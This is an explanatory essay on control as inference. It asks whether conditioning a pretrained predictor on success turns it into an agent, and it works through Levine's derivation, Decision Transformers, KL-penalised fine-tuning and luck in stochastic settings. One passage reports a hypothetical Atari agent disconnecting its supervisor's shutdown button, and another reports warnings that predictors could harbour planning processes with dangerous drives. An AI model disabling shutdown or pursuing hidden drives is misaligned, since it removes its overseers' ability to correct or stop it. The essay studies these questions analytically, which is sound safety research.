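# Whether control as inference makes pretrained predictors latent agents

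## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Control as inference, also called "planning as inference", treats choosing actions as a probability problem. It assumes the goal has been reached and infers which actions most probably led there, whereas ordinary planning starts from the present and searches for actions that will achieve the goal. Imperial College London presents it as an idea from robotics and describes the first step as imagining success.

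The method is relevant to language models and similar systems because they learn to predict recorded data. If acting well is a kind of prediction, a system that predicts well enough might already contain a capable latent agent that could be elicited just by adding the right assumption. Researchers disagree about whether this follows, and much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "agent".

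### Predictors, agents and conditioning

Chess is the simplest case. As Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) observe in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, a model that can predict a grandmaster's moves can also generate new moves, and so can play. To have it play, someone gives the model the game so far, reads off the probabilities for the grandmaster's next move, plays the most probable one on a real board, waits for the opponent's reply, adds both moves to the record and queries the model again. The model is the same whether it is used to predict or to play, but in play its output determines moves on the board.

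This model is a predictor, which is a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence, given what came before. A language model is a predictor whose sequences are text. A pretrained predictor has been fitted to a large body of recorded data, such as a database of games or much of the internet, but has not yet been trained on the success of its own actions.

A trajectory is one complete sequence of situations and actions, such as every position and move of a chess game in order. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policies need not be good or deliberate. Picking a legal move at random in any position is a policy, and so is a grandmaster's habit of play, as far as probabilities can capture it.

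"Agent" is harder to define. Douglas and colleagues use the word loosely, for an entity that acts in the world in a setup like reinforcement learning (training in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts to score higher). By that definition, the chess predictor becomes an agent as soon as somebody lets it move the pieces, which leaves little to dispute. The dispute requires a narrower definition, in which an agent is a system that selects its actions because of the outcomes they lead to.

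*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the difference with two tic-tac-toe players. One searches ahead through the possible continuations, assuming the best reply at every turn. The other looks up each position in a giant table and plays the move listed there. Both play the same games. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching player is still optimal, but the table player loses to almost anyone. Only the searching player chose moves based on where they led, and nobody could have learned this by watching the original game.

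The remaining term is conditioning, which means assuming that an event happened and recomputing all other probabilities by Bayes' rule. With recorded data, this means discarding the cases in which the event did not happen and counting again. Suppose a predictor has learned from 100 chess games that all passed through the same position. White retreated a bishop in 80 of them and won 40. In the other 20, White sacrificed the bishop and won 15. The predictor's action prior, which is the probability it gives each action before anyone assumes success, is therefore 80% for the retreat and 20% for the sacrifice.

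If we count only the games that White won, 55 remain. White retreated in 40 of them and sacrificed in 15, so the probability of the retreat falls to about 73% and that of the sacrifice rises to about 27%. Calculating action probabilities this way for each position gives a new policy, called the conditioned policy. The action prior is p(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, and the conditioned policy is p(a | s, success). In the example, the conditioned policy shifts towards the sacrifice because it wins more often, but the shift is small because the players in the record seldom chose it.

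The grandmaster case needed no conditioning, since the recorded player was already strong. A predictor fitted to games of every standard would play like a typical player, so it would need conditioning to play better. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* illustrates the difference using the Atari game Breakout. Without conditioning, a predictor trained on human games mimics typical human play. When conditioned on a high score, it tries to play like a human who gets a high score.

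### One claim and three readings

Cases like these motivate the claim that a sufficiently good predictor is one conditioning step away from a capable agent. This claim can mean at least three things, which require very different evidence.

On the formal reading, the claim is that a predictor and a condition together define a policy. If a predictor's sequences include actions and outcomes, and it gives success a probability above zero, then its action probabilities conditioned on success fit the definition of a policy. This is a mathematical result that holds however good the predictor is. It does not establish how well the policy performs or how long it would take to compute.

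On the practical reading, the conditioned policy is also capable and takes little computation to obtain. These are two separate empirical claims, since a policy could perform very well but take centuries to compute, or be computed instantly and perform badly. Someone who expects to make a language model a competent worker by adding a line to its prompt holds the practical reading, whether or not they have heard of control as inference.

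The strong reading is that the predictor is already an agent before anyone conditions it on anything. The literal claim conflicts with this, because something one step away from being an agent is not yet an agent. But the word "latent" makes it easy to confuse the two. The difference matters because, if the strong reading were true, a predictor that only answered questions might already choose its answers for their effects on the people asking.

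### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics dates from around 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman noticed that estimating the hidden state of a linear system from noisy measurements takes the same equations as steering such a system optimally. The only difference is that time runs in the opposite direction. This correspondence between inference (estimation) and control (steering) is called "duality".

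Later researchers extended the connection well beyond linear systems. Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) lists several lines of work that arrived at it under different names, including Todorov's on the Kalman duality (2008) and Toussaint's on stochastic optimal control (2009). It also lists Ziebart's maximum entropy reinforcement learning (2010), which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for scoring highly, and Kappen's KL-divergence control, which penalizes a policy for departing from a default pattern of behaviour. The derivations differ, but Levine considers the underlying framework and objective the same.

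In much of this work, an engineer wrote the probabilistic model for a particular machine or task. With sequence models, the model is learned from data instead. The Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues (2021) applies a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to records of play, with situations, actions and rewards encoded as one long sequence. To get an action, the user sets the desired total reward and lets the network predict what follows. Douglas and colleagues place this method in the same family as control as inference, along with the work of Korbak and colleagues (2022), who gave a Bayesian account of a common form of post-training. Post-training is the further training that a pretrained predictor receives before its makers deploy it. By then the probabilistic model could be a network trained on human writing, and the question of latent agents applied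 to existing products.

### Who holds which reading

Sergey Levine's tutorial is the natural reference for the formal reading. He describes decision making as "simply an inference problem in a particular type of graphical model", where a graphical model is a diagram of which uncertain quantities depend on which. The equivalence is exact when the dynamics (the probabilities with which the environment moves to its next state after an action) are deterministic, and needs an approximation otherwise. For simplicity, he also takes the action prior to be uniform, so every action is equally probable at the start. He makes no claim about predictors fitted to human records, so his tutorial does not establish the practical or the strong reading. Douglas and colleagues give the version relevant to pretrained predictors. They start from whatever policy the records contain and define an operation that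 conditions it on reward. They are the sharpest critics of the practical reading, but they accept the formal one and build on it, so the dispute is over how useful this operation is.

Some papers openly support the practical reading. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* predicts that agents made by conditioning on high reward should perform tasks at the upper end of human ability but not much beyond it, because they still mimic human records. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* goes further. It proposes training a transformer to simulate the loop of action, state and reward, and as evidence that this works it cites a conference paper that reported state-of-the-art results.

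*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* is more guarded. It says that a Decision Transformer conditioned on high reward should produce a pretty good policy, but notes that the network chooses actions by predicting what a player with that reward would do, which may differ from the best thing to do. In its example, an Atari player's supervisor has a 1% chance in any game of pressing a shutdown button that cuts the player's reward to zero, and the player can disconnect the button without penalty. The optimal policy disconnects it as early as possible, but a predictor conditioned on a high score need not, and presumably will not if the high scorers in its training data mostly left the button alone.

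Douglas and colleagues deny the practical reading. They write that in most cases, a model's ability to predict a capable expert does not yield a comparably capable agent. They attribute the shortfall to the structure of the recorded data. If they are right, a larger model or more data of the same sort would not remove it, but retraining the model on its own actions could. They support their claim with proofs about small formal problems and experiments with small networks on simple games, and they leave full-scale language models to future work. "In most cases" is therefore much broader than what they tested. Their counterexamples do establish that predictive accuracy alone guarantees nothing about the quality of the resulting play.

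Outright defenders of the strong reading are harder to find. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* comes closest. It mainly argues that systems able to act will outcompete systems that only advise, but it also warns that an intelligent enough advisory system will contain planning processes that could discover dangerous drives of their own. It adds in a parenthesis that this seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, turned out to imitate agents well after training only to predict text offline, and it describes imitation learning as a form of reinforcement learning. This places agents, or something like them, inside a predictor, but does not call the predictor as a whole an agent.

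The denials of the claim are more explicit. *One path to coherence* grants that an ideal predictor has a utility function, in the sense that its behaviour maximises something, but defines that function only over the predictor's outputs given its inputs, so the predictor is indifferent to the state of the world. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a purely predictive model would never turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions, unless it were predicting an agent that would. This conclusion depends on the work's stated assumption that the model makes each output the best available prediction, rather than choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

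The most recent denial is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes honestly predicting what agents do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. It argues that suitable training can produce a predictor with no stake in the effects of its predictions. It allows that others could use this predictor in an agentic system, with explicit code around it supplying the agency. But the predictor is a proposal, and would learn from statements labelled to separate what somebody claimed from what somebody directly observed. Part of the reason for proposing it is that ordinary pretraining on human writing plausibly leads a network to imitate human drives. The paper is therefore closer to the strong reading about existing pretrained predictors than its title suggests. An earlier case for the same design, *Superintelligent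 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledges the worry that agentic behaviour could emerge unexpectedly even in a system trained to be non-agentic, but gives reasons for not expecting it.

Three objections recur in these exchanges. The first is that the goal comes from whoever chooses the condition. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a related idea, that goals belong solely to the human operator, as an old reflex that is sound for calculators and compilers. The second objection is that the inference is the hard part, so calling it "one conditioning step" may hide most of the work of finding good actions. The third is that a predictor without a condition has no objective for its outputs to serve.

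## How conditioning on success turns a prediction into a policy

In the chess example, counting only the games that White won raised the probability of the bishop sacrifice from 20% to about 27%. The counting was easy because a win is a yes-or-no event. Most tasks have a range of better and worse outcomes, and a reward measures how good each one is. To condition on doing well, we first have to turn the reward into a yes-or-no event, which Sergey Levine does by adding one variable to the model.

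### The success variable

Suppose a courier can cross a town by three routes. The bridge route gets the parcel across on time, the park route is one minute late and the market route is two minutes late. The reward is minus the number of minutes late, so the routes have total rewards of 0, −1 and −2. The dynamics are deterministic because each turning always leads to the same street. A predictor trained on 3,000 past deliveries, 1,000 by each route, gives each route a probability of one third.

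Levine attaches a success variable, O, to every step of a trajectory. (His own name for it is the optimality variable.) O is 1 if the step succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward fixes the probability of success:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A reward of 0 makes success certain. With a reward of −1, the probability of success is about 0.37, and with −2 it is about 0.14. In the courier's case, we can think of success as the customer accepting the parcel. The customer always accepts a parcel that is on time, but accepts about 37% of those a minute late and 14% of those two minutes late.

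Rewards can't be positive in this scheme, because a probability can't exceed 1. Levine points out that this is a weak restriction. If the rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from all of them gives an equivalent problem with no positive rewards.

The exponential is convenient because it turns sums into products. Rewards add up along a trajectory, while the probabilities of separate successes multiply, so the probability that every step succeeds depends only on the total reward. For example, two delays of one minute reduce that probability as much as one delay of two minutes.

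Other definitions of success lead to different methods. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) observes that the cross-entropy method, an established planning algorithm, amounts to counting a trajectory as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold.

### Conditioning on success at every step

We now assume that every step succeeded and apply Bayes' rule. Write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its total reward and p(τ) for its probability before anyone assumes success. Then:

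p(τ | success) = p(τ) × exp(R(τ)) / p(success)

The denominator, the average probability of success over all trajectories, only makes the results add up to one. The first factor, p(τ), combines the action prior with the dynamics. Levine's uniform action prior is a constant, so it drops out. This leaves the trajectory's probability under the dynamics multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, that probability is either one or zero given the trajectory's actions, so only the reward matters among possible trajectories.

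In the courier example, applying the formula is equivalent to counting accepted parcels. The customer accepts all 1,000 parcels that came over the bridge, about 368 that came through the park and about 135 that came through the market. Of these 1,503 parcels, 66.5% came over the bridge.

| Route | Total reward | Before conditioning | After conditioning | After conditioning, with rewards doubled |
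|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Park | −1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Market | −2 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

A courier who followed these probabilities would still take the slowest route on 9% of days, even though it is the slowest in the predictor's records. The calculation is correct, because conditioning finds how often each route occurs among the successes, and late parcels sometimes count as successes. Each route's share is proportional to its prior probability times its chance of success. To get the best route every time, somebody has to go beyond conditioning and pick the most probable trajectory. Levine shows that with deterministic dynamics, this step is ordinary planning.

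Larger rewards narrow the gap between conditioning and maximising. If we double them, the customer accepts only 14% of parcels that are a minute late and 2% of those that are two minutes late, and the bridge's share rises to 86.7%. If we multiply the original rewards by five, it exceeds 99%. The probability of acceptance is usually written as exp(r/b), where b is a "temperature", and a lower temperature means a stricter standard of success. As Millidge and colleagues note, conditioning becomes ordinary reward maximisation as b approaches zero.

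Karwowski and Douglas (2025) prove in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* that, with deterministic dynamics, the doubling gives the same policy as conditioning on success twice, using the first result as the action prior for the second. For example, starting from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and applying the original rewards again gives the last column of the table.

Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, is related to reward in a similar way. It describes agents that act to make their future states match a distribution of preferred states. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) show that choosing whole action sequences this way maximises reward when the preferred distribution puts all its probability on the trajectories with the highest reward. A distribution that gives some probability to worse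 trajectories, as the courier's does, represents a weaker preference.

### From trajectories to a policy

So far we have probabilities for complete routes, but a policy must give the probability of each action at each junction. Suppose the first junction leads to the park or the main street, and the main street later divides into the bridge and the market. Levine computes the policy backwards from the end of the trajectory, using quantities called backward messages.

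The message β(s, a) is the probability that every step from now on succeeds, given the current situation and action. The message β(s) is the same probability before we know the action. It is therefore the average of β(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the action prior:

β(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) × β(s, a)

At the last step, β(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)). At any earlier step, it is the chance of success now multiplied by the expected message from the next situation, s′:

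β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × β(s′)

The sum runs over every situation that could come next. Once we have the messages, Bayes' rule gives the conditioned policy:

p(a | s, success) = p(a | s) × β(s, a) / β(s)

Success at earlier steps doesn't appear in this formula, because given the current situation it carries no further information about the action.

For the courier, we start at the second junction, where the bridge has a message of 1 and the market has a message of 0.135. Past couriers who reached this junction divided evenly between the two, so its message is their average, 0.568. At the first junction, the park has a message of 0.368, and the main street has the second junction's message of 0.568 because it adds no delay. One third of past couriers took the park and two thirds took the main street, so the first junction's message is the weighted average, 0.501. This matches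 the 1,503 parcels accepted out of 3,000.

The conditioned policy therefore takes the park with probability 0.333 × 0.368 / 0.501, or 0.245, and the main street with probability 0.755. A courier who reaches the second junction takes the bridge with probability 0.5 × 1 / 0.568, or 0.881. Multiplying 0.755 by 0.881 gives 0.665 for the whole bridge route, as in the table. Karwowski and Douglas prove that, with deterministic dynamics, conditioning one action at a time always produces the same distribution over trajectories as conditioning complete trajectories.

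Levine then takes logarithms, which makes the connection to reinforcement learning visible. He defines Q(s, a) as log β(s, a) and V(s) as log β(s). Researchers in reinforcement learning already use these letters for the value of an action and the value of a situation. With deterministic dynamics, the messages obey

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

so the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. This has the form of the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning backwards from a goal. The conditioned policy becomes p(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which favours an action to the extent that its value exceeds that of the situation.

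An ordinary planner gives a situation the value of its best action, whereas V here is a "soft maximum" that lies between the best value and the average. At the second junction, the two actions have Q values of 0 and −2. An ordinary planner would give the junction a value of 0, the average over past couriers is −1, and the soft maximum is −0.57. The soft maximum is below 0 because the message is calculated as if the courier will choose at the second junction as past couriers did. This assumption causes other problems in longer tasks. The recursion also needs a message for every situation that might follow, which is trivial in a town with two junctions but can require a lot of computation elsewhere.

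### What the derivation proves

With deterministic dynamics and a uniform action prior, the conditioned policy maximises the sum of expected total reward and the policy's entropy, rather than reward alone. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Levine derives this result by comparing the trajectories that a candidate policy would produce with the trajectories that result from conditioning on success. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Under these assumptions, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising that sum.

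We can check this on the courier's routes. Always taking the bridge earns a reward of 0 and has an entropy of 0, for a total of 0. Choosing a route at random earns −1 on average and has an entropy of 1.10, for a total of 0.10. The conditioned policy earns −0.42 on average and has an entropy of 0.83, for a total of 0.41, the highest any policy can reach.

Under deterministic dynamics, conditioning on success gives the optimal policy for entropy-regularised control, also called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. It gives the optimal policy for reward alone only in the limit of very large rewards, so the exact result is narrower than the claim that planning is inference.

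A pretrained predictor doesn't have a uniform action prior. Levine says that assuming one loses no generality, because we can fold any other prior into the reward by replacing r(s, a) with r(s, a) + log p(a | s). This is mathematically correct, but it changes the objective for a predictor fitted to human records. If people took an action in one of a hundred similar situations, the added term is a penalty of 4.6. If they took it half the time, the penalty is only 0.7. The conditioned policy therefore trades off the stated reward against resemblance to the records. An action with a prior probability of zero has an infinite penalty, so the policy never takes it, however large the reward.

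The equivalence weakens when chance affects the dynamics, because conditioning on success then changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of the actions. As a result, the calculation overestimates the chance of good luck. Levine corrects this by keeping the dynamics at their true probabilities and searching only for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the conditioned distribution. This is variational inference, which replaces an exact answer with the nearest one from a restricted family. The rule for Q then adds the expected value of the next situation to the immediate reward, and the resulting policy again maximises expected reward plus entropy.

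In a stochastic environment, entropy-regularised control is equivalent to a particular approximation of conditioning on success, while exact conditioning gives a different policy. This matters for the claim about latent agents because conditioning a pretrained predictor on success gives the exact version unless someone adds Levine's correction.

### Return-conditioned sequence models

The derivation doesn't include a way to obtain the messages from a predictor fitted to data. One solution is to skip the messages and train a network to output the conditioned action probabilities directly. Millidge and colleagues call this kind of method amortised inference. The network learns a general mapping from situations to action probabilities during training, whereas iterative inference computes them afresh for each situation.

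*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early example. Each step in its sequences lists the return-to-go, the situation and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward the player collected from that step to the end. In the courier's records, a delivery through the market would read "−2, first junction, main street; −2, second junction, market". The program can write −2 at the start because the delivery is already over and its result is recorded.

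During training, the network receives a stretch of this sequence, 30 steps long for most of the Atari games, and learns to predict only the actions. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting situations and returns but found no improvement. Because the return-to-go comes before the action, the network learns the probability of each action given the return that followed it. This is a conditioned policy in which the success event is "the remaining reward equals this number".

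When the model runs, a program carries out each action the network outputs, reduces the user's desired return by the reward received, adds the new situation to the sequence and queries the network again. Conditioned on a return of 0, a perfect model of the courier's records always outputs the bridge route, because no other route in the records had that return. Conditioned on −1, it outputs the park route. The exponential success variable gave the bridge a probability of only 0.665, so the choice of success event makes a large difference to the policy even with the same records.

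Chen and colleagues' clearest demonstration used a small game in which the player must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in a third. The training data came from players acting at random, who succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these attempts, the return-conditioned network succeeded 94.6% of the time. A network that imitated the same attempts without a condition succeeded 1.6% of the time. Imitating only the successful attempts gave 95.1%, as expected if conditioning is equivalent to discarding the failures.

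The benefit was less consistent on Atari games. Chen and colleagues used 1% of another learning system's recorded experience and scaled the scores so that 100 represents a professional player. Compared with plain imitation, return conditioning raised the score from 139 to 268 in Breakout and from 85 to 106 in Pong. It made no clear difference in Qbert, where it scored 15 and plain imitation scored 17. These averages come from only three training runs each, and the Breakout runs varied widely. Imitating only the best 10% of the Breakout data scored 29. Chen and colleagues suggest that when data is limited, the conditioned network gains by also learning from poor games.

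They also varied the desired return to see whether the network followed it. In every task tested, the returns it achieved correlated strongly with those requested, and in Pong the two matched almost perfectly. In Seaquest, the network sometimes beat the best recorded game when asked for a higher return. This is evidence that conditioning on a return controls behaviour, but each network trained on a single game with the return written explicitly into every step, and a language model's training text has no such entry.

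Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later simplified the design in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. They show that only the latest return-to-go affects the predicted action, so there is no theoretical reason to give the network the earlier ones. Removing them improved performance and reduced computation. This fits Levine's derivation, in which past success doesn't affect the choice of action once we know the current situation.

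A harder problem is trajectory stitching, which means joining the good opening of one recorded attempt to the good ending of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the central limitation of these models. If no recorded attempt was good from beginning to end, a request for a high return matches nothing in the data, even when the data contains every piece of a good solution.

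### Reward fine-tuning as conditioning

The second implementation changes the predictor itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce texts that score highly, while penalising it for moving away from the pretrained predictor. If x is a complete output, p is the pretrained predictor and q is the model in training, the quantity to maximise is

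E[r(x)] − b × KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. The second is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

q*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a single action in a given situation, the optimum is proportional to p(a | s) × exp(r/b). This is the conditioned policy from before, with the pretrained predictor as the action prior and b as the temperature. Fine-tuning to the optimum is therefore a Bayesian update of the predictor, in which the reward plays the part of the evidence.

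*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole trajectories. Substituting the formula for q* turns the objective into b × log Z − b × KL(q ‖ q*). The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only if q equals q*.

Suppose a pretrained model answers complaints rudely 60% of the time, curtly 30% and politely 10%, and the developers assign these answers rewards of −2, −1 and 0. With b = 1, the optimum is 28% rude, 38% curt and 34% polite. The polite answer has the highest reward but isn't the most common, because the pretrained model rarely gave it. Halving b to 0.5 makes it the most common, at 66%, with curt answers at 27% and rude ones at 7%.

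Korbak and colleagues derive the same formula from Levine's success variable. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and b is 1, then the optimal model is exactly the pretrained predictor conditioned on its text being inoffensive. But the score from a reward model trained on human preferences needn't be the logarithm of the probability of any event, so exp(r/b) is a likelihood the developers constructed. The algebra is the same, but the predictor may never have learned anything about the evidence it is updating on.

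When the model writes the whole text, the dynamics are deterministic because each word it chooses is added to the text so far. But if a user's reply or a search result supplies part of the sequence, applying the formula to the complete exchange brings back the problem of stochastic dynamics, because it would reweight text the model doesn't control as well as the model's own words.

### When post-training stops fitting the formula

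The clearest exception is reward training without the penalty. When b is zero, the pretrained predictor is no longer part of the objective and is only the starting point for training. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several outputs if they tie. In the complaints example, the model would give its politest reply every time.

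They call this "distribution collapse" and stress that it doesn't require a faulty reward or a failure to explore. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would produce it, since any probability on a second-best output lowers the average reward. They cite less fluent and less varied output as signs of collapse in earlier experiments on translation, summarisation, story generation and several other tasks. A model trained to this point is a reward maximiser, and calling it a conditioned predictor would be misleading.

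Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, and that another method, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by moving the model towards a target distribution. They conclude that the usual recipe works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. This is a good argument for treating models trained with a substantial penalty as updated predictors, but it doesn't apply to models whose developers weaken the penalty until the reward dominates.

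The formula also describes an optimum, which training may stop short of and the network may be unable to represent. Korbak and colleagues distinguish failing to reach the target distribution from specifying the wrong one. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, average reward rose throughout training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the pretrained model.

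*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a set threshold often has much the same effect in practice as an explicit KL penalty. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty yields more measured reward than early stopping but no more true reward, which is what the developers want. A model trained without an explicit penalty could therefore end up close to a conditioned predictor, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

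Fine-tuning on examples instead moves the model towards the distribution of those examples. If they are the pretrained model's own outputs with the failures removed, fine-tuning is another way to amortise conditioning. But the result needn't resemble any update of the original predictor if people wrote the examples to show the model something new.

Prompting and fine-tuning a model are both sometimes described as conditioning, but Karwowski and Douglas regard the exact relationship between them as an open problem. A prompt conditions a predictor on text that comes before its answer, whereas the success variable concerns how the answer turns out. The derivation does not guarantee that asking for a good answer in the prompt has the same effect as conditioning on getting one.

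## Why conditioning can credit luck and hidden knowledge to an action

Conditioning on success can favour the wrong action even when the predictor is perfect and the calculation is exact, because an action recorded before a success may have done little to cause it. The person who took it may have been lucky, or may have known something that the record leaves out.

### How luck enters the calculation

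In the courier's town, each route always took the same time. Suppose another courier must choose between a ferry and a toll road. The ferry is on time one day in ten and ten minutes late on the other nine days, while the road is always three minutes late. The reward is again minus the number of minutes late, so the ferry averages −9 and the road −3. A courier who wants the shortest average delay should take the road.

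Under the same exponential rule as before, customers accept the 100 out of 1,000 ferry deliveries that were on time and almost none of the rest, because exp(−10) is about 0.00005. They accept about 50 out of 1,000 road deliveries. If past couriers used the two routes equally often, two thirds of the accepted parcels came by ferry, so the conditioned policy takes the ferry 67% of the time. This raises the average delay from the couriers' six minutes to seven.

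Conditioning has overestimated the chance of good luck. Ferries are on time 10% of the time, but among accepted ferry parcels the figure is 99.96%. In Levine's recursion, the value of an action under stochastic dynamics becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where E is the average over the situations that could come next. Because of the exponential, the best outcome dominates this average even if it is rare. The ferry's value is log(0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−10)), or −2.30, which beats the road's −3 although the ferry's true average is −9.

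Levine explains this risk-seeking by showing that exact conditioning is equivalent to planning as if the agent could change the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. The penalty for turning a 10% chance into a certainty is log 10, or about 2.30. The ferry's score is therefore the reward for a punctual ferry minus this penalty, even though the courier cannot make the ferry punctual.

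Levine's variational correction removes this option and replaces log E[exp(V(s′))] with the ordinary average, E[V(s′)]. The ferry then scores −9, and the corrected policy takes it about once in 400 days. But to apply the correction, someone has to specify which parts of a sequence are the agent's choices and which are the environment's responses. A pretrained predictor assigns probabilities to both in the same way.

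Increasing the rewards makes the problem worse here, although it brought the conditioned policy closer to the best one when the dynamics were deterministic. Doubling the rewards raises the ferry's share from 67% to 98%, because a parcel that is three minutes late then has almost no chance of acceptance. Dividing them by ten gives the road a 63% share, but a policy that only weakly prefers the better option isn't much use.

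### Return-conditioned models in games of chance

The Decision Transformer has the same weakness, since it conditions on the total reward that followed an action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a game that has three actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and two that are gambles. The training data comes from a player who picks actions at random.

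If we ask for a return of 1, the matching records include every case of the safe action and half the cases of one gamble, whose average return is −2.5. The model therefore picks the safe action two thirds of the time and the gamble one third. Its expected return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17, although the safe action always returns 1. More data can't help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions.

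Paster and colleagues also prove which goals a conditioned model can reliably achieve, assuming it can use the whole history so far and has learned the action probabilities perfectly. Such a model achieves a goal every time if and only if conditioning on that goal leaves the probabilities of the environment's responses unchanged. A return of 1 fails this test because it implies that any gamble paid off, while "take the safe action" passes because it implies nothing about luck. In an earlier draft, they stated the result for models that see only the current situation, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the published theorem requires the full history.

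Their alternative method, ESPER, conditions on average returns. It first trains a network to sort the recorded trajectories into groups, such that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help a second network predict the environment's next response. This prevents the groups from separating lucky trajectories from unlucky ones. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average and trains a return-conditioned model on these labels. In the gambling game, the groups could simply be the three actions, so a lucky gamble would be labeled −2.5 instead of 1.

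They compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action. The other two tasks were Connect Four, against an opponent who sometimes fails to block the rightmost column, and a short version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The best possible average on each task is 1.

| Task | Conditioned on return | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
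|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over three training runs. The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful, because the paper's text says that this model never averaged more than 0.2, and a simpler network trained the same way scored 0.24. ESPER scores higher on either figure, but the margin could be small or very large. The results for 2048 show most clearly that the problem isn't a shortage of data, because return conditioning did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

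Chen and colleagues' original tests didn't reveal this weakness because Atari games are close to deterministic. Paster and colleagues say most standard benchmarks for learning from recorded data are too. They give conversation and driving as examples of tasks that aren't, because other people's behaviour is unpredictable from the agent's point of view.

### When luck does little harm

It might seem that a little randomness should do only a little damage. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that it depends on how rare the requested return is. They prove that the gap between the return requested and the average return achieved is at most

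ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance that the environment departs from its usual response, α is the proportion of recorded attempts with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If few attempts had that return, α is small and the bound is loose, because even rare flukes can make up a large share of the matching records.

In one of their examples, a good action gives a return of 1 in 99% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while a bad action gives 0 in 99% of attempts and 1 in the rest. (The 99% is for illustration.) Suppose that in 10,000 recorded attempts, people chose the good action 100 times and the bad one 9,900 times. Each action then has 99 successes, so a model asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, which is much better than the recorded average of about 0.02 but far below the 0.99 it could get by always choosing the good action.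 Asking for a different return doesn't help, because the only other return in the records is 0.

When the dynamics are fully deterministic, return conditioning finds the optimal policy, provided that the records include the best possible return and the user asks for exactly that return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in stochastic environments, asking for a high return selects actions whose best outcomes are very good instead of actions with a good average outcome.

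*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a result more favourable to conditioning. When success is a yes-or-no event, exact conditioning never lowers the probability of success, even when chance affects the dynamics. The ferry example is consistent with this result. Conditioning raised the proportion of accepted parcels from 7.5% to 8.3%, so a courier who cared only about acceptance would benefit. The average delay got worse because the exponential rule rewards punctuality out of proportion to the minutes saved.

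Russo's remedy is to make the probability of success increase linearly with the reward. Suppose customers accept all parcels that are on time, 70% of those that are three minutes late and none that are ten minutes late. Of 1,000 parcels sent by each route, they now accept 100 from the ferry and 700 from the road. The conditioned policy takes the road 87.5% of the time, and the average delay falls from 6 minutes to 3.75. The dynamics are as random as before, so the harm came from the mismatch between the success event and the courier's real objective.

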